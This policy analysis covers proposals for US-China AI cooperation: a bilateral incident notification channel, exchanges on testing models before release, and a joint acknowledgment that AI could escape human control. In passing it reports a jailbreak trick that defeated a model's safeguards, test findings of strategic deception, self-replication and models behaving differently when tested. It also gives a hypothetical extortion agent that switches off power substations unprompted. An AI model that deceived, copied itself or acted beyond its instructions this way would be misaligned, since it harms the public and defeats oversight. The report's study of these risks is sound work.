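A second IAPS paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, covers only the notification procedure. Writing after the May summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue for a light, bilateral, voluntary and formally recognised mechanism that could expand later. It would carry facts about incidents that endanger both countries: malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, thefts by third parties and accidental cross-border effects. They want cases where one government has evidently attacked the other handled elsewhere, and they rule out using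 the channel to assign blame or trade intelligence.

Elmgren and Koh base their three-tier procedure on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers, makes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. Sharing is continuous and depends on a relationship. Reporting starts when an event meets set criteria, and it usually goes one way, from a company to an authority that can demand it. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because neither government would have that authority over the other.

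The designs differ most over the role of the armed forces. Ruhl wants one line for civilian and military incidents, while Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because military contacts are especially likely to stop in a political dispute. AIRID would divide the work between civilian and military bodies. That seems better for routine talks, but in the first hour of an incident nobody may know whether it is civilian or military, so whoever receives the alert must be able to bring in officials from both sides.

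### Who should answer

The word "channel" could describe three quite different arrangements.

| | Leaders' line | Duty desk | Technical contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A president or close aide, with interpreters | Trained officers working in shifts, day and night | Engineers at a testing body or cyber agency |
| First contact | Hours, if the leader wants to talk | Minutes | Minutes in office hours, perhaps a day otherwise |
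| Best use | Saying what a government intends and promising restraint | Passing on the first facts and finding the right people | Identifying the model and working out how to stop it |
| Main weakness | Every call is a political event | Officers can say nothing useful without prior authority | Engineers cannot speak for the military |

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up three channels for cyber incidents. They would connect their computer emergency teams, send urgent messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms control notices around the clock, and open a voice line between the White House and the Kremlin. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but it did not settle the dispute.

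For the typical AI incident, a duty desk is more useful than a line between presidents or between engineers. Presidents have little to discuss until someone has established the basic facts, and engineers may be asleep when the incident happens. The desk's officers can also exchange test messages every day, so both governments know the line works. Operators on the original Moscow hotline did so every hour.

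Ruhl acknowledges that using the existing lines would be cheaper, but Elmgren and Koh find them unsuitable. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, while the Slammer worm did most of its spreading within ten minutes. The people on these lines also lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and they have no agreed definitions or procedures for handling one.

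### Rules for the first alert

The hardest rule to write is which events to report. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job. A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for security studies (CISS) suggests using the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Only misuse and malfunctions produce events that a duty officer could report.

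The IAPS definition would cover a power cut but not the Australian case, which endangered nobody and needed no large-scale response. Yet a similar episode in a Chinese military network would be one of the best reasons to have a channel. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow addressed the same problem by including events that might be misunderstood. It required notice if a warning system detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could similarly require notice of any event that could do serious harm in the other country or that the other government could reasonably take for a hostile act.

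How quickly either government can use the channel depends on reporting inside its own country, since governments usually hear about AI incidents from companies. Under the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI, companies have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity, and 60 days after resolving it to file a final report, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Those deadlines are workable for regulation but too slow for a crisis. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but would start on the channel anyway because waiting could take too long. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked in September for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical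 infrastructure. Without something similar, US officials may first hear about an accident at an American laboratory from China.

The European code also calls for more than one early message could contain, including a timeline, the harm done, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective steps and the root cause. In the first hour, an official might know the time and place and suspect that AI played a part, but finding the root cause may take weeks. A sensible rule would require a short first message within an hour or so, with gaps marked and a time given for the next message.

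Evidence matters because a bare denial is worth very little. To see why, suppose that American officials put the chance that Beijing ordered an attack at 40%. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial barely changes the estimate:

P(guilty | denial) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 1) ≈ 0.39

Now suppose Beijing sends server records that American engineers can compare with their own. Say that an innocent government could supply matching records 80% of the time, and a guilty one could forge them 10% of the time:

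P(guilty | matching records) = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.08

The figures are invented, but the difference between 39% and 8% comes entirely from whether a guilty government could easily have sent the same thing. A channel should therefore carry files as well as speech.

The receiver must also know that a message is genuine. Software can now imitate an official's voice, and a criminal who could forge an alert might persuade a government to shut down its own networks. Digital signatures address most of this risk. Each desk signs its messages with a secret key, and the other checks the signature with a matching public key that officials exchanged in person. For anything serious, the receiver would also call back on a second line. Both lines should stay off the public internet, because it may have failed in the crisis.

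Officials may not use the channel unless its rules protect the sender. A Chinese official who reports that a Chinese model has escaped its developer's control gives Washington material for a press conference, a lawsuit or another export restriction. An American official who describes the software flaw behind an incident tells China how to exploit it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours, and many Western analysts believe its intelligence services see those reports.

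The two governments could agree that sending an alert does not admit fault, that neither will publish the other's messages without consent, and that the sender may leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. These rules would help, but they can't undo a disclosure. The best protection is to use the channel only to establish what happened, not why. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls the 2015 promise by both countries not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. The promise soon failed, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

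### An invented case: a blackout in January

In one hypothetical case, a criminal group in a third country downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, removes its safety training and builds an agent to extort money from American companies. One of the servers the group rents is in Shenzhen. By 2 a.m. one day in January, 3 p.m. in Beijing, the agent has locked the billing computers of an electricity company in the American Midwest. Looking for more leverage, it gets into the control system and, without being told to, switches off several substations. In freezing weather, 400,000 homes lose power.

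Without a channel, the day might go like this.

- **Hour 1.** The company knows that its switches opened without a command from staff. It calls the federal authorities. Beijing knows nothing.
- **Hour 3.** Investigators find traces of the Chinese model and traffic from Shenzhen. They remember Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that American agencies attribute to China and that placed intruders in US power and water systems. They fear that this is the opening move of a conflict over Taiwan.
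- **Hour 6.** Chinese officials learn of the blackout from American television, along with the claim that China caused it. The ministries they have asked deny involvement, but no ministry can be sure about the others. They fear a pretext for sanctions or worse. The Foreign Ministry calls the accusation groundless, as it has done after intrusions that Washington is certain China carried out.
- **Hour 10.** US Cyber Command prepares to disable the server in Shenzhen and begins probing the network around it. Chinese defenders see an American attack under way, and the PLA raises its alert level. American satellites notice.
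- **Hour 24.** Power is back in most homes. The cloud company in Shenzhen has found the rented server and told the local police, who have no reason to tell anyone abroad.

With a working duty desk, the same facts reach the two capitals in a different order.

- **Hour 1.** The American desk reports an unexplained power failure in which AI may have played a part. It accuses nobody, asks whether China has seen anything similar and promises another message within two hours.
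- **Hour 3.** Investigators identify the model and the server, and the desk sends both names. The Chinese officer acknowledges them and wakes nobody, since it is early evening in Beijing. American officials still fear an attack, but they have a question out and are waiting for an answer.
- **Hour 5.** The Chinese desk replies that the cloud company has cut off the server and kept its records. The same customer attacked a Chinese water company two days earlier. The desk attaches an extract from the records. It adds a warning from the model's developer that agents of this type often leave a second copy running elsewhere.
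- **Hour 6.** The times in the Chinese records match the electricity company's own. Some American officials suspect a staged alibi, but the president now hears that criminals are the likeliest culprits. In Beijing, officials worry that their candour will end up in a congressional hearing.
- **Hour 10.** Engineers find the second copy before it acts. Cyber Command has not touched Shenzhen.
- **Hour 24.** Power returns at about the same time as before. Several senators want to ban Chinese models.

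The homes are cold for just as long in both versions, but with the channel neither military acts on a wrong guess. That benefit depends partly on luck, because the group happened to use a server in Shenzhen. If it had worked entirely from elsewhere, Beijing would have had no records to send and little to offer beyond a denial and the developer's advice. If a Chinese agency really had switched off the power, the replies would probably have been late and vague. American officials would have learned something from that too, though they could easily have read too much into an ordinary bureaucratic delay.

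### What the existing lines have done in crises

The two countries set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh. China did not use the defence link when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs. A former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk recalls that the PLA did not connect a call, and suggests that an AI hotline might also go unused in a politically sensitive incident.

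The link has worked at least once when it was needed. In late 2020 American officials learned that the PLA seriously feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. Ruhl recounts that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to reassure the Chinese side, reportedly promising to call ahead if an attack were coming. Governments keep most such calls secret, so others may have gone well without the public knowing.

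In the failures, China had been publicly aggrieved or accused, and Washington was the side that wanted to talk. In 2020, by contrast, the Chinese military was afraid and wanted to know what the Americans were doing. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that an AI channel would work best if an incident frightened both governments before either had blamed the other, which is another reason to send the first alert early.

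The MMCA has a better record, with interruptions. The PLA missed a meeting in December 2020, and Beijing cancelled the talks after Pelosi's visit. They resumed in April 2024. The November 2026 meeting in Shanghai, where the two militaries reviewed conduct at sea, fits their usual agenda. But the MMCA consists of scheduled meetings at which officers discuss past encounters. Its survival is good evidence that AIRID could define terms, exchange information and review incidents afterwards, but almost no evidence that anyone would answer a call during an incident.

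### Whether Beijing would keep the line open

Critics conclude from this record that China treats hotlines as a reward for good relations and withdraws them when it objects to US actions. On this view, an AI hotline would fail when it is most needed, and Beijing might demand concessions before opening it. Chinese strategists have criticized crisis lines too, comparing them to seat belts for a reckless driver because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast.

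Elmgren and Koh answer that neither government has a motive to withhold the channel as leverage if both feel they need it. They think Chinese interest is growing, because the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has recently singled out technology escaping control as a danger. The seat-belt argument is also weaker for AI, since a Chinese model can cause trouble abroad without any American ship going near China, and Beijing would then need to explain itself. The September agreement shows that China was willing to accept a channel in principle, but it was packaged with tariff cuts, so outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing asked for something in return.

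The hope that a civilian host would protect the channel is less convincing. Five of the eight measures that China announced after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan suspended civilian cooperation, including work on climate change and illegal drugs. The other three cut military talks. Washington has also withdrawn contact, as in February 2023, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had flown over the United States.

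Ruhl sees the ignored calls as a reason to invest more in hotlines, since the habit of using them has to be developed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw some movement in that direction in September. In ABC News' report on the summit, Wang interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable.

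Some of the silence may be procedural rather than punitive. Chinese officers generally cannot speak to foreigners in a crisis until the leadership has settled its position, which can take days. If that is the main problem, a written channel with a pre-approved form would help a good deal, because a duty officer could acknowledge and forward a message without commenting on policy. An alert can also help without a reply. In 1999 and 2001 the Americans needed somebody to talk to, but a message that a drone has malfunctioned achieves much of its purpose once the other side has read it.

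An unanswered channel could still do harm if officials took silence as a sign of guilt. In the blackout case, an unanswered question at hour 3 might raise more suspicion than not asking. Daily test messages would reduce that danger because both governments would know before a crisis whether the other side was still answering.

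## Exchanges on how to test advanced AI models

Testing a model before release could prevent some of the incidents that the new channel is meant to handle, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Bessent said the two sides also expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He was speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, in the same speech in which he described the channel.

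Only the American side is known to have voiced this expectation. The September announcement of the AI dialogue promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which may or may not include testing. The phrase "best practices" dates from the May summit, when Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. By November, Bessent was applying the phrase to tests before release. He discussed military AI, chips and trade in a television interview after Shenzhen, but Reuters reported nothing from it about testing.

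### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It has four parts, which a test from July 2026 illustrates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up.

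1. The task set is what the model has to do. Here it was an attack in 32 steps on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.
2. Elicitation is the way testers draw out a model's abilities: the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
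3. Scoring turns the results into numbers. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.
4. A threshold is the score at which somebody has to act. The published assessment has none. It ranks Kimi K3 against other models but gives no level at which a developer should hold a model back.

The parts differ in how much a rival could learn from them.

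| Part | Fairly safe to share | Better held back |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Subjects, difficulty, public question sets | Private tasks, and tasks containing real weapons knowledge |
| Elicitation | How many attempts and how large a budget testers allow | The particular prompts and tools that raised a score |
| Scoring | Marking rules, error bars, treatment of refusals | Detailed results that show where a closed model is weak |
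| Threshold | The kind of harm that should cause alarm | Exact scores on dangerous skills, which give a weapons builder a target |

Private test tasks need protection even when they contain nothing dangerous, because a developer who has seen them can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score then shows only that the model was trained on the test.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak most

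Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, start from four risks that a country runs when it works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up.
- It could expose secrets outside AI, for example if a study of AI hacking needs a detailed picture of a country's own networks.
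- A hostile partner could use its access to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these risks to four areas and judge the first two in the table below less challenging than the others.

| Area | Why it is easier or harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research: ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Easier, because it mostly confirms what a developer already knows | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security; a partner could build a hidden flaw into the method |
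| Protocols: written procedures and good practice | Easier, because they record shared knowledge and need no access to a model | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Harder, because computers bought for safety research can also build dangerous systems | A partner could tamper with the equipment |
| Evaluations | Harder, because techniques that bring out hidden abilities can also improve a product | Joint tests may give outsiders privileged access to models and testing systems |

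The paper cites the instruction to "think step by step" as a technique that is useful for both testing models and improving products. It helps testers by bringing a model closer to its best performance. It also improved results on many tasks, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A tester who shared a new technique of this kind would also be sharing a way to improve products.

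Bessent picked a subject from the harder half of this ranking. But an exchange of best practices resembles a protocol more than a joint test, as long as the two sides swap written procedures and do not access each other's models. Within evaluation, Bucknall and colleagues also find limited risk in jointly written question sets, research on why scores are unreliable, and tests for false or biased answers.

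The ranking compares risks but not benefits, and it relies on researchers' judgement, without a record of past leaks to test it against. Verification research may look safe partly because so little of it is ready to use.

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by QOSHE as *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer propose a simpler rule, which is to share how to run a test but keep its content private. The two countries could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weak points, and when to use other AI models as the attackers. They would not reveal which attacks worked. Singer is also one of Bucknall's co-authors, so the two works are not fully independent. The rule is a good first filter, but it would have allowed the countries to share "think step by step", because that is a way of running a test.

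### Five forms an exchange could take

**Shared vocabulary** is the least sensitive subject for exchange because it involves no secrets. Testers would agree on what terms such as "red team" or "safeguard" mean in both languages. This is not trivial, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts both a dialogue on terminology and technical exchanges on evaluation among the narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. The incident channel also needs agreed terms.

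**Published methods** come next. Each side would present guidance it has already released and take questions. CAISI has plenty to present. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to tests that a computer runs and marks, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. (That draft uses the names SI for the technology and CAISSI for the centre.) These documents are public, so a meeting would add only the reasoning behind them and the mistakes that led to it, which is often the part working engineers find useful.

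In **a joint test of an open-weight model**, both teams would download the same model, run the same tasks and compare results. Neither would need access to the other's computers. There is a precedent among allies, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried joint testing in 2024 on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The main risk is that a team would reveal its elicitation skill, meaning how it gets the best performance from a model. If one team gets a much higher score from the same model, the other will want to know how, and the first may prefer not to explain.

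**Comparing results on agreed tasks** goes further because it could cover closed models. Each country would test its own systems and send the other the scores. This could reveal how strong an unreleased model is and where it fails. The receiving country could not check the scores.

**Visits or secondments** are the most sensitive. An engineer who spends a month in the other country's testing body sees its tools, its unfinished work and how its staff operate. Security services in both countries would suspect the visitor of spying, and they would have some reason to. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor can also count as an export. A two-day workshop in a third country would give engineers much of the same benefit while revealing far less.

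The US and China could start work within months on shared vocabulary, published methods and perhaps one joint test. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practice without binding either country to restraints. One subject he suggested was how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This would suit a first meeting well because the problem undermines every tester's results and can be discussed without disclosing what a particular model can do. At the same event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI but thought standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

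The exchanges could still fail if the wrong people take part. Knight and Singer blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on the United States sending technical experts while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They would bring in researchers who work outside government but close to it, for instance from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that represents Chinese institutions abroad. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for talks between government technical experts, and compares an exchange on red-team methods to Cold War cooperation on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection.

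### What American and Chinese testers have published

CAISI has tested Chinese models regularly since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first results in September 2025, and results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, followed in December. In 2026, CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026) and on GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (CAISI 2026). It then tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British.

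| Published | Model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models, 19 benchmarks | Behind the best US models, most of all in software and hacking. A common trick for getting round safeguards made the most secure one answer 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, eight benchmarks of ability | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models on hacking and software tasks |
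| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to a US model released six months earlier; mixed results on safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | 32% on a test of writing attack code, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks, against 20 on average for the best US models |

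The attack-code test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their hacking tests, so they based the model's overall hacking score on this one benchmark. The simulated network also had no human defenders and no penalty for intruders who were easy to detect. Kimi K3 succeeded there once in ten attempts, which shows that it can take over a small, badly defended network on its own once it has a way in.

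Chinese officials long concentrated on what they call content security, which means stopping models from producing politically unwelcome text. Chinese researchers test for a much wider range of risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of severe risk. According to Knight and Singer's summary, most models showed biological and chemical risks, and several showed warning signs of strategic deception. The laboratory set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" beyond which a developer should suspend work, and it found no model over a red line. In another 2025 test, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves to run elsewhere without human help, though this result depends heavily on the tools and instructions the researchers supplied.

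These bodies of work complement each other. CAISI measures gaps between models in great detail, but its published summaries on Chinese models contain no lines like Shanghai's. An American visitor might naturally ask about those lines, particularly how the laboratory decided where to draw them.

Chinese and Western testing practices are already converging somewhat without an agreement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published the model's ExploitBench score and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. CAISI and UK AISI had used the same public benchmark on Kimi K3 the month before. A Chinese company and two Western governments were measuring the same dangerous skill on the same tasks, which is most of what a joint test would need.

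Exchanges on testing are much further along among allies. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the other members of an international network of government testing institutes, along with companies and technical organisations, in San Diego to compare practices for automated evaluations. China does not belong to the network.

### When two teams get different scores

Suppose an American and a Chinese team run the same 200 tasks on the same open-weight model. The Americans report that it solved 40% of them and the Chinese report 52%. The teams first have to ask whether luck could explain the gap. The standard error, a measure of how far the difference between two such scores typically strays by chance, is

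√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is about 2.4 times as large. If the teams' methods were really equivalent, a gap this big would turn up less than 2% of the time, so they should look for a difference in method.

That formula is meant for runs on two separately drawn sets of 200 tasks. Since both teams used the same tasks, they can learn more by comparing results task by task. Suppose both runs solved 70 tasks, the American run alone solved another 10, and the Chinese run alone solved another 34. The standard error of the gap then falls to about 3 points, and the engineers can examine the 44 tasks on which the runs differed. This is a good reason to exchange task-by-task results for an open-weight model, where they reveal little.

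Next, the American team changes its own set-up one piece at a time. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| American set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| As first run | 40% |
| With the larger token budget that the Chinese team allowed | 46% |
| Also with a tool that lets the model run its own code | 50% |
| Also with a marking rule that accepts right answers in the wrong format | 51% |

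The last point could easily be luck. Disclosing the budget and the marking rule is harmless. Disclosing the tool might not be, but the Chinese team could keep it private and still say that a coding tool added several points. If the two governments had agreed on 50% as a warning level, the first American run would have cleared the model and the Chinese run would have flagged it. A shared threshold is of little use until the teams also agree on a budget, a set of tools and a way of marking.

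Testers sometimes report different scores for the same model. CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking at 56% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while Moonshot had reported 71%. In its later report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' and attributes this to differences in prompts, token budgets and scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and its next step.

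DeepSeek and CAISI also disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models. On DeepSeek's figures it matched American models about two months old, and on CAISI's it matched one about eight months old. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, which makes a fault in CAISI's set-up unlikely. Much of the disagreement came from each side's choice of tests. CAISI included some that developers could not have trained on, such as a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on that test, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 78%. On a public mathematics contest, the two scored 97% and 100%.

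To combine such uneven results, CAISI puts models and tasks on one scale, rather like chess ratings. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the distance between its ability and the task's difficulty:

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 800 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,260. On a task with difficulty 800, the Chinese model would succeed half the time and the American one about 93% of the time. An average of raw scores can hide a gap of that size if many of the tests are nearly too easy for both models. This may partly explain why Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by China Daily, put the top Chinese models only about 3% behind in October, though DeepSeek had also released a newer model by then.

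Testers also have to specify what a score describes. ExecutiveGov reports on NIST guidance that separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A government worried about real attacks needs the second figure, which is less certain because the 200 tasks are only a sample. If two teams have not settled which figure to report, they could agree on every answer and still publish different error bars.

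### Leaks, propaganda and unequal access

An obvious objection is that the leading country gives away more than it gets. American testers know more about drawing out the abilities of the strongest models, because they work with the companies that build them. The objection is hard to answer for secondments or for joint work on hacking and weapons tasks, but it has little force for published methods, which Chinese engineers already have. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States decided in the early 1960s to share the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Advice on error bars and marking rules can likewise be shared without revealing anything dangerous, unlike a collection of successful attacks on safeguards.

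Beijing is more likely than Washington to worry about propaganda. NIST presented its 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". CAISI was acting on Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. A Chinese tester could reasonably wonder whether better testing methods would only help promote American products. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would welcome a mutual exchange on evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being absorbed into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

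CAISI's later work is more restrained. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and found signs that it resisted some attacks better than other Chinese models did. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick only the flattering ones. A joint exercise could adopt the same rule, test one model from each country and require both teams to approve the published summary.

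An exchange would also have to leave out politics. CAISI measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Beijing would not help refine that test, nor would Washington help refine China's tests for forbidden content. Hacking and models that evade control are better subjects, because a failure there could hurt both countries, whichever one built the model.

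Unequal access is the hardest of the three problems to fix. CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it on rented machines. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the British and American testers also had access to closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their capabilities. Chinese testers have no comparable access. OpenAI has blocked connections from China to its API since 2024, and Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership since 2025. Chinese testers can at most use the public versions of these models, where a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's abilities.

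Washington is unlikely to open closed models to Chinese testers, and American companies would resist if it tried. An American open-weight model is the closest thing to reciprocity available now. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, and CAISI used it that year as one of its comparison models. Its age makes it suitable for a first exercise because little about it is still secret. Each team could test gpt-oss and a Chinese model of similar strength, with full access to both.

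For closed models, the UK could talk to each side separately about what its testers have learned, as Knight and Singer suggest. UK AISI already works with CAISI, so Beijing might not regard it as neutral. Researchers have also built early versions of secure testing environments in which a tester can run private tasks without revealing them to the model's owner. A Chinese team might one day use one to examine an American model that stays on American computers. The team would still have to trust that the model behind the interface was the one the company planned to release, and research on how to verify this is still at an early stage.

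Bessent spoke of testing models "before their release", when neither government can examine the other country's models. Even Chinese models are closed until their developers publish the weights. For now, an exchange could improve the tests that each country runs on its own models, but each government would still have to trust the results the other reported.

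## A joint acknowledgment that advanced AI could escape human control

In a joint acknowledgment, the US and Chinese governments would state publicly that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, to the point where nobody could correct, stop or contain it. This would partly settle which dangers the two countries are worried about. Their testers can compare methods for years without agreeing on that.

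The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, made this proposal in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks. The paper called on Trump and Xi to state jointly that they were worried about loss of control and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also proposed that they promise talks on how to slow, or "pace", development of the strongest models. The two presidents met later that month and issued no such statement, though each government has separately made some of the same points.

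### Why officials need the sentence

A sentence from the president acknowledging that advanced AI could escape human control would give civil servants in Washington a reason to work on the subject with Chinese counterparts. Scientists can warn about the risk without anyone's permission, but a civil servant who wants to spend a week discussing it with Chinese counterparts must justify that to a superior, and possibly to a congressional committee.

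In China the leader's wording matters at least as much, because ministries and companies study it to learn what they should do next. In DigiChina's *Forum*, several specialists discussed Xi's keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

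An acknowledgment would also give the other measures an agreed basis for dealing with loss of control. Without one, the incident channel could still carry a warning about an AI-assisted attack on a power company. But if a developer reported that its model had copied itself to computers abroad, no agreed text would make the officials on duty responsible for handling the report.

The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take part. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably trusts its own control over Chinese laboratories more than it trusts an American company under pressure from investors. This is a guess about motives, but it fits a government that puts stability first.

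### Three claims a text could make

The two governments could acknowledge that loss of control is possible, that it is serious enough for joint work, or that certain AI abilities should trigger action. These statements differ greatly in what they would require of each government. The wording below is invented.

| Claim | Possible wording | What a government takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is possible | "Advanced AI systems could come to operate beyond human control." | An admission that its own companies' models might do so |
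| It is serious enough for joint work | "The harm could reach both countries, and our officials will study it together." | Meetings, staff and criticism at home |
| Certain abilities should trigger action | "A developer will halt work on any system that can copy itself to outside computers without permission, and will tell its government." | Rules for companies, and a test that both sides accept |

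The think tank's proposed statement makes the first two claims. As a start on the third, the think tank wanted officials at the September talks, before the presidents met, to try to define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down in future. It took that phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which wanted to separate real threats from technological competition.

Even acknowledging that advanced AI could escape human control might embarrass China a little, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. An official who signed such a statement would probably face questions about that policy soon afterward.

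### What Beijing has said

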